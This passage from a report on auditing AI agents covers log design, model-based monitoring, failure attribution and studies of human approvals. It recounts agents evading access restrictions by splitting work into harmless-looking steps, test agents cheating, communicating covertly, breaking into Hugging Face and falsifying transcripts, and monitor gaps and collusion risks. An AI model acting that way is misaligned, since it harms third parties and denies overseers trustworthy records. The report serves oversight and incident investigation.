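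A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals, because if an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect. *Right to History* lists completeness among its guarantees, but the guarantee covers only actions that pass PunkGo's permission check and fit within the agent's remaining budget. In one test of 20 actions, the five that exceeded the agent's permissions left no entry. With that design, an auditor of the basket session would never learn that the agent first tried to delete everything older than 30 days. PunkGo could log refusals with a change to its settings, according to the paper. Its guarantees also don't hold against someone with full administrator access to the computer, one of the people the shop is worried about.

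A cryptographically signed approval proves that somebody used the administrator's key to approve a particular command, but not that the person read the command carefully or understood it.

### Where to capture events

The most important design decision is where to capture events, because later protections cannot repair a false or missing entry. The recorder should be outside the agent's reach, so that the agent cannot edit entries, turn recording off or act without being recorded. A log inside the agent program is the easiest to set up but the hardest to protect from the agent.

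| Place of capture | What it can record well | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent program | Instructions as the model received them, permission prompts, answers, tool calls and blocked attempts | Anything the agent deletes or prevents the program from logging, and side effects of commands |
| Gateway that carries calls to tools | Exact calls and replies, and calls that the gateway refused | Calls by another route, changes to local files, and most of the conversation |
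| Target system, such as the database | What actually changed, whichever route the request took | The instructions behind the request, and attempts that never arrived |

The PocketOS deletion shows why recording in only one place is not enough. The agent went straight to the cloud host, so a gateway for approved tools would have recorded nothing, and the host could not have recorded the task the agent was working on. A company can rely on a gateway only if it blocks the other routes.

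Gaps also arise without misconduct. In the product that *Persona-Execution Separation* describes, tool calls in one mode never passed through the component that checked permissions, and the timing data for that check was empty. A company that assumed one component handled every call could have the same gap in its log for months.

*ElephantBroker* (2026) captures tool calls at two points. A hook in the agent program intercepts each call before it runs, and a separate program between the agent and the model scans the model's replies for tool requests that bypass the hook. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts the recorder in the operating system, beneath the agent program, and adds a chained entry for every decision to allow or refuse a tool call.

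To test a log for gaps, *Mandato* (2026) proposes restarting the gateway and cutting off the services it needs, then calculating the share of calls recorded at the receiving end that also appear in the log. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect, but the paper presents only a plan, without results. The test can't count calls missing from the receiving end's list, so a different administrator should control each log.

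Some processors can prove to an outsider which program they are running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on one, which could provide stronger evidence that nobody has replaced the gateway, but they have not built this. Even then, an action that avoided the gateway would leave no entry in its log.

### When the log is missing

If the agent's log is gone, an auditor can often rebuild part of the session from the database's log, the repository's history and the cloud host's records. This is harder when several agents contribute to a report and somebody copies it into an email without any of the logs.

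*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover which agent wrote which passage. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the model's odds of picking each piece of text. A reader cannot see the difference, but an auditor with all the keys can score short stretches of text against each key and mark where the best-matching key changes.

*Auditable Agents* reports that, in groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the pieces of text to the right agent. In another test, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, and the method's agent-level accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. An auditor could use such a result as a lead, but it would be reckless to blame anyone based on it.

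The method also works only if the keys are already in use when the agents write. This requires control over how the model picks its words, so a company that uses another provider's model would probably need that provider's help. The method assumes honest agents, and the researchers leave deliberate attacks on the signal for future work. Even a perfect result would show only who wrote a passage, not which commands an agent ran or whether anyone approved them.

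### Protecting what people said

People have at least as much reason as agents to change the record. After the double charges, the engineer might want to add "check with the payments team first" to her original request. Her manager might add the rule about payment code to the instruction file and claim it had been there all along. If only the record of the agent's actions is tamper-evident, either change would make the agent look disobedient.

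The shop should record instructions and actions in the same chain. When the engineer sends a request, the software should store it somewhere other than her laptop before the agent starts work. The first entry of each session should include a hash of the standing instructions as the model received them. If someone adds a rule the next day, the instructions will no longer match that hash. The order of the entries shows whether an instruction came before or after an action.

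The harness can also lose an instruction during a session. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary (compaction), which may leave the instruction out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording, at each compaction, which of the user's constraints the summary kept, along with a hash of the full transcript. Without that entry, an auditor would find the instruction at the start of the session and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

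Approvals need a signature from the approver as well as from the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues advise tying the approver's identity cryptographically to the specific action, because otherwise the log contains only a name that the software filled in. The administrator's signature should cover the exact command and the count of 212,000 baskets, so nobody can attach it to a different deletion. The agent must also not be able to use her signing key. If the key is in a file on her laptop, an agent running there might sign for her. Keeping the key on a small security device that she has to touch would prevent this.

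An engineer who gave the wrong ticket number should leave the original entry in place and add a correction that points to it. Removing personal data is harder because deleting text from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt the text, store it separately and put only the hash of the encrypted version in the chain. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. *Right to History* proposes this but has not implemented it. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether it satisfies European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

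A manager could use the same method to destroy an embarrassing instruction. The shop should require a second person to approve destroying a key, and should record in the chain who asked, who agreed and why.

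## Reviewing agent records and reconstructing incidents

Once the furniture shop has a record it can trust, somebody has to read it. Most sessions end without a complaint, so nobody has a particular reason to open them. If a company's agents run thousands of sessions a day, people can't read them all, but a model can, and it can pass the suspicious ones to people.

### Routine review by a model

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews its own coding agents. A monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model checks each session within 30 minutes of its end. It receives the whole conversation, including reasoning traces, tool calls and results, and assigns a category and severity to anything suspicious. People see only the sessions it flags, which reduces scrutiny of employees' ordinary work.

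Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's staff were provoking misconduct to test the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

In one flagged session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised some of its work and split it into steps that each looked harmless, before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged the evasion. Revising the prompt made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. A reviewer who saw only the agent's actions could have described the evasion but would not have known that OpenAI's prompt contributed to it.

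Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but 0.1% of ten million sessions is still 10,000 sessions. The monitor raised at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 sessions it covered, so 10,000 uncovered sessions might contain about one if they were like the rest. They probably differ, because they come mainly from custom or local setups, and an engineer who builds an unusual setup may also give the agent unusual access.

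OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in the real sessions it does cover. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI says the test is easier than real work in several respects.

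A deployer can roughly estimate its monitor's miss rate by planting sessions with known misconduct. If it plants 50 and the monitor flags 45, the monitor catches about 90% of that kind of misconduct, and perhaps much less of other kinds. People should also read a random sample of the sessions the monitor passed. Even if 300 sampled sessions are all clean, though, a million passed sessions could still include thousands with misconduct.

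OpenAI uses a model to monitor agents built on the same model, so the monitor might help an agent hide something. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agrees that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but still prefers the strongest models as monitors for now, because the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly sees is agents focusing obsessively on completing the task, or on seeming to. Several monitors, including older models, also check each session. This approach is reasonable for agents that break rules clumsily, but it is weaker against collusion because older models from the same company may share the newer one's blind spots.

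The same researcher expects an agent's reasoning traces to reveal any plan to evade the monitor. The reliability of those traces therefore matters for routine review as well as for investigations.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The shop learns which session to look at from an alert or a complaint. The reviewer then has to find the step that caused the problem, which may have come hundreds of steps before anyone noticed something was wrong.

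Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of tracing a failure to the error that caused it. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The task is to identify which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

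People find it hard to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Three experts spent 31, 30 and 23 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later improved on these results in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, correctly identifying the responsible agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the responsible step in 50.0%. They train a small model on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like. This model ranks the steps of a failed run by how unusual they are and keeps the top 20%, along with the steps just before and after them. A language model then identifies the agent and step from this shorter record.

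Filtering helps because long records make language models less accurate. But on the 58 longer failures, which come from a hand-built system, the combination still found only 31.0% of the steps. *FALAT* (2026) reports a similar gap for a method that follows the dependencies between steps, which scored 46.0% on runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% on runs from hand-built ones.

| Source | Material | Correct agent | Correct step |
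| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | All 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | All 184 failures | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | The 58 longer failures | 72.4% | 31.0% |

Production sessions can be much longer than the ones in Who&When, which average about 22 steps. The 1,140 failures in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps, and the 50 failures in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) have a median log of 286,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). In the second study, the researchers repeatedly pushed Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it had not yet examined, and its F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed causes. Merely letting the model continue gave 0.479. An auditor who uses a model for this work should therefore treat its first answer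 as a draft and send the model back to specific parts of the log.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The Who&When dataset contains what agents produced but leaves out much of what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the dataset's failures from the agents' outputs alone. They built a test of 220 failures with complete records, including the original task, the messages each agent received and the system's configuration.

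A model that could search the complete record found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Its step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without either the inputs or the configuration data. Letting the model restart the system from a suspected step and try a change raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

This is good evidence for keeping the instruction record, even when an investigator only wants to know what the agent did wrong. The benefit could differ in size at a company like the shop, because the tests use research tasks, not production incidents. The model also had the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have, even when they know the outcome was bad. Without the correct answer, step accuracy with the complete record was 26.1%.

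Disagreement about which step was responsible comes partly from the definition. In the sofa case, the agent's resend code was an early error, and correcting it would have prevented the double charge, so it is the responsible step under Who&When's rule. Chen and colleagues look for the moment when failure became inevitable. They attribute the failure to a missed check if someone later in the process was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and didn't. Under a similar rule for people, the colleague who approved the release would be responsible. Both answers are useful, but the auditor should say which rule was used before anyone uses the answer to assign blame.

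Experts who independently labelled these failures reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If experts with complete records disagree this often, a company shouldn't discipline an engineer just because a single model's output identified her instruction as the decisive step.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

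*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that several causal explanations can fit the same complete record, and that blaming the last visible error confuses where a failure was detected with what caused it. Test labels can hide this mistake. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always blaming the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests.

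Canale and Soulis test each diagnosis by acting on it. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. When an agent fails, another model examines the run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It also restarts the agent five times with its original action, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The score for replacing the original action *a*ₜ at step *t* with *a*′ is:

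score(*t*, *a*′) = share of successful runs with *a*′ − share of successful runs with *a*ₜ

If four of the five corrected runs succeed and one of the five uncorrected runs does, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

On 62 failures averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Intervening at the last step is a shortcut that works on labels, but forcing a strong model to do it here lowered its score by 17.1 points. The ranking of the models is unreliable because no difference between any two of them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

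A successful repair shows that a different action at that step would have made the run succeed, but not that the fault began there, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. A later action can sometimes compensate for an earlier mistake. The simulated shop also returns to exactly the same state every time, which a real shop with live customers cannot do.

In a second test, a model watches a run as it happens, sees each irreversible action before the agent takes it, and may replace one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five tested as a live supervisor. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than afterwards. A deployer that wants a model to stop bad actions should test it on stopping them, even if it writes excellent incident reports.

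### Reasoning traces and explanations as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes the agents' reasoning traces at length, so it shows unusually well what such traces can prove.

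The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and some had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to cheat, and many wrote about it openly. One agent wrote in its trace, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence?" Others acknowledged in theirs that attacking Hugging Face was outside the assigned task. These traces are strong evidence that the agents had this information before they acted, because they wrote the text beforehand and could not have adapted it to the outcome unless they could edit the record later.

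A trace can also contain a false belief. The agents thought an automated scorer would read their records to check how they had solved each task, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers and could have got full marks by submitting them. Their traces show why they kept looking for ways to cheat, but an investigator who relied on the traces to learn how the test worked would have wrongly concluded that the check existed.

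It is hard to establish that the reason given in a trace produced the action, because a model can write down a respectable reason while something else in its input has more influence on what it does. An omission from the trace is even weaker evidence of what influenced the agent. If a trace never mentions a shop's payment rule, the agent may not have received the rule, or it may have received it and not written about it.

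The auditor can test a stated reason by running repeated trials with and without the cited factor, as with the payment rule. Suppose the basket agent wrote in its trace that it chose a 30-day limit because of an old comment in the code. If it chooses 30 days just as often with the comment removed, the stated reason was wrong.

METR noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read it. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have had little reason to make their reasoning traces look good because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on them. If so, whether a model's reasoning is candid depends on how the provider trains it, and an auditor can't assume that another provider's model or next year's version will be as candid.

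An agent's later explanations, such as the PocketOS agent's widely quoted "confession", are even weaker evidence, because the agent may learn from the question that something went wrong and what answer is expected.

### A procedure for investigating an incident

An investigator can combine these methods in six steps. The sofa customer's four payments show how each one works.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Suspend automatic deletion, then copy the session record, the database's log, the instruction file and the model version to storage the agent cannot reach. Take away the agent's access before repairing anything, because a repair can erase the traces of what happened.
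2. **Put events in order.** Clocks on different systems disagree. If the shop's log has a payment request leaving at 23:14:07 and the payment company's log has it arriving at 23:14:31, the clocks are probably about 24 seconds apart. After correcting for this, the investigator can check whether the first payment went through before the shop sent the second request.
3. **Compare the agent's log with independent ones.** The shop's software may have logged three failed payments and one success, while the payment company logged four successes. The disagreement is itself a finding, because it shows that the software treated a missing reply as a failed payment.
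4. **Recover the instructions.** Find the engineer's exact request, the standing instructions the model received, and what the colleague saw before approving the release. Messages from other agents count as instructions too.
5. **Test rival causes.** If the customer clicked four times, the website's log will contain four clicks. If the agent's code resent the request, there will be one click and four requests. If the payment company made the mistake, there will be one request and four charges. Trial runs with and without the payment rule can then help explain why the agent wrote the code.
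6. **State confidence finding by finding.** The investigator might be certain that the new code caused the extra charges, fairly confident that the agent never received the payment rule, and unable to say whether the colleague read the code.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, grades evidence about an incident on three levels. Level A is attributable evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable reporting that makes clear where a claim comes from. Level C is unverified inference or a claim found only in an AI-generated answer. Investigators may use Level C material to raise questions but not to establish facts.

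The scale helps trace where claims come from, but it does not measure whether the speaker has an interest in the outcome. For example, a company's account of its own mistake is level A. Raftari accepts that much of the public record comes from the companies involved and does not claim that the comparison is forensically independent.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts, many millions of tokens long.

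Some of the agents' messages were lost before the investigators arrived. The agents communicated through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, and this erased an earlier set of messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. When OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator access to the systems running the store. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially changed the messages, but cannot rule it out.

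The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their method.

They then checked 100 random messages from the message board against the transcripts, looking for the action that had sent each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, and some ended early.

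Agents had also falsified parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately misrepresented. The true share is probably higher, because the detection software missed cases the investigators already knew about. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests. METR argues that if agents had managed to falsify records on a large scale, the investigators would probably have found some medium-sized attempts too. This is plausible, but such a search is least likely to find the forgeries that succeeded.

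In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. An auditor who relied on the same transcripts could still be misled, which is a strong practical reason to keep records where agents cannot reach them and to compare them with logs from other systems.

The agents' **instructions** came partly from OpenAI's prompts, which told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability. Once on the message board, agents also received assignments from other agents. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point taken on work traceable to a single coordinating agent. A record of only people's messages would have left out much of what directed these agents.

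METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the test's answers. The agents' traces support this, and they already had a way to generate the answers, so they had less reason to steal them. The investigators could not test the explanation by running the same agents again, because about 95% of them used an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it left the traces and messages as the main evidence of motive.

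### How reliable were the investigators' own agents?

Three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of the agents' work.

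The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, one of the agents under study used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

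METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. This gives some support to the objection about models reviewing their own kind. There is no evidence here of deliberate collusion, but a sympathetic reading can also hide misconduct. Two easy precautions would be to use a model from another provider for part of the review and to give people the original text behind every serious finding.

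METR also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without these agents. Their analysis was imperfect, but the realistic alternative was to review a much smaller sample, which could have missed how the agents worked together.

### Scope and access

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out earlier misconduct during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. It also left out three questions that METR had said such an investigation might cover: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how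 training had produced the behaviour.

These limits matter because there were earlier warnings. According to Raftari, who draws on OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had seen both the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access by 26 May. Monitoring detected agents probing the network on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. The investigators could describe the agents' conduct in detail and knew part of what people had told the agents, but they knew very little about people's decisions to let the agents continue. They did not ask whether the people at OpenAI who had these warnings should have stopped the tests.

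OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it, but readers can't verify this.

METR says it also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction. It took no payment beyond the computing credit and stands by its conclusions, but an investigator who depends on invitations still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

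OpenAI improved the investigators' access as the work went on. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, which would tend to make the agents look more focused on Hugging Face than they were. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen more simply by whether the agent had used the message board. It also let them question nine of its researchers.

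### When discovery comes late

Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' full transcripts, but according to Raftari, it did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation sessions for cases where its models had reached real systems during security tests, and disclosed three in July. It found a fourth, from January, only when it examined sessions it had left out of the first review, and disclosed that one in September. Raftari concludes that finding no incidents means little unless the organisation can show that its search covered everything. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of sessions first and compare it with an independent count, such as the bill for using the model.

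The delay was also long in a case involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme. An AI agent accessed the portal on 18 June 2026, but nobody discovered this until August. The government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Delays like this should determine how long a company keeps its records. If logs expired after 30 days, an entry from 18 June would have disappeared on 18 July, before anyone in the Medicare case knew there was something to investigate. With a 60-day limit, it would have disappeared on 17 August, and an investigator who started in late August would have had nothing to preserve. A company also has to keep records of actions and instructions for the same length of time. If it keeps database logs for a year but deletes conversations with agents after a month, in September it could prove that an agent opened a customer's file in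 June but couldn't show what anyone had asked the agent to do.

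## What recorded approvals and instructions show about people

Suppose the furniture shop has kept its records long enough, and an investigator opens the entry for the payment release. It contains the colleague's name, a time and the word "approved". This is good evidence that the colleague looked at the change and judged it safe only if people usually do so when an agent asks them for permission. Several studies have now measured how people respond to such requests.

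### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

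The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user checks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which suggests that human approvers can't be relied on to catch what the software misses.

The results clearly show approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

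In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That is not alarming in itself, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no when they are reading. (Rejecting a plan may only mean preferring a different design, so 39% is not the rate at which people notice danger.)

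Anthropic tested its own product and published the results to explain why it was changing the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably assume a test environment was safe. A developer whose own database is at risk may check commands more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual, and these testers still approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands.

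In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found more caution among 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those 7. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they had few prompts to get through and the actions were everyday ones, such as spending money or deleting something.

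Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group let through about 60% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked. An auditor who finds the rule "ask before deleting" in someone's settings therefore has little reason to assume that it stopped any deletions.

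Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review agents' permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so fatigue may do less damage where the stakes are obvious.

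### What a logged approval proves

An approval is evidence of safety only to the extent that people approve safe actions more often than dangerous ones. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | safe)

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Nearly all real prompts are presumably safe, so the 97% approval rate for real prompts can serve as an estimate of the rate for safe ones. The ratio of the dangerous rate to the safe rate is then 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89. If one request in 100 is dangerous, about 0.9 in every 100 approved requests are dangerous too. With the 5% blocking rate after 50 prompts, the ratio rises to 0.98, and an approval is almost no evidence that the action was safe.

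The 86.4% in this calculation comes from paid testers, and the 97% comes from developers doing their own work. If developers are more careful with their own code, their approvals are stronger evidence than the 0.89 indicates.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in the same people. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an approver can see the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

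Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The ratio in the table is the unsafe approval rate divided by the safe one:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 39 s |
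| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33 s |

A recorded "approved" can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on what was on the screen. Hossain and colleagues call the study exploratory. It had only 20 unpaid volunteers per interface, and the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert.

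Refusals are more informative than approvals. Volunteers who saw only the short description refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of safe ones, so a refusal multiplied the odds that a request was unsafe by about 5.4. The figure was almost the same when the consequence was on screen. Anthropic's numbers give about 4.5, though the same caution about mixing populations applies. If the shop's agent retries an action that somebody has refused, an auditor should look at that session before any in which people approved everything.

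In financial auditing, PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a management review was effective. It tells auditors to find out what the review was meant to catch, how detailed it was, what information the reviewer used, and how the reviewer investigated and resolved anything unusual.

An auditor can treat agent approvals in the same way, by picking a few and asking what the approver saw, how many prompts they had answered that day and whether they have ever refused one. Timing helps a little. Someone who approves a 40-line script in two seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes two minutes may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

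The shop could also use Anthropic's method and occasionally show its approvers a dangerous command that cannot run. After a few months, it would have refusal rates for its own staff on its own systems, which would be better than any published figure. Staff should know in advance that such tests happen.

### Which approvals are worth having

Even a careless approval is worth recording because it identifies someone who could have said no and whom a manager or a court can question. The shop should therefore keep every approval, but count one as a safety check only if the approver had a realistic chance of spotting a problem.

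That is a reason to show people fewer approval prompts, with more information in each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second can produce a worse outcome, because routine questions use up attention the person needs for the dangerous action. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. The shop might ask for approval only of whole plans, payments, changes to production and anything it cannot undo, and show the consequences each time.

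According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which gives the approver the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approvals were a factor in 31 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. For an approval like this, the organization needs to keep the version of the script as well as the command, or nobody will be able to tell later what the approver agreed to.

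Repeated approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat them as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks. When a user clicks "don't ask again", that single decision, which they may have made impatiently, also approves later commands.

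### When a classifier approved

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so in many logs no person will have approved the individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles actions instead. Edits inside the project folder and some tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, and a second stage reasons about the action only if the filter flags it.

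The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get past the check, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

Anthropic tested an early version of the auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it let 17% through. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. An unauthorised action was therefore about 0.17 times as likely to pass as an ordinary one, so a pass from this classifier is much better evidence of safety than a tired person's click, even allowing for the small number of dangerous cases tested. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

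However, the classifier can pass an action that the user never approved. In most of its misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated a user's remark as permission. For example, when one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission for a forced overwrite of the code's history.

When a classifier approves an action, the log should label it as approved by software and record the classifier's version, the rules in force, the user messages the classifier received, and who turned the mode on or left it as the default. Actions that never reached the classifier need a different label. The fast filter gives no reasons, so most approvals will have no explanation, but an auditor who has the user's messages can check in a minute whether they authorized what the agent did.

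### How people instruct a machine when they stand to gain

Approvals are reactions to something an agent proposes, whereas people give instructions earlier and can word them more carefully, including with thought for how the instructions will make them look later.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a simple game. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning as many US cents as the number they reported. Anyone could earn more by reporting a six every time. One group made the reports themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

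- by rules, writing down what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls
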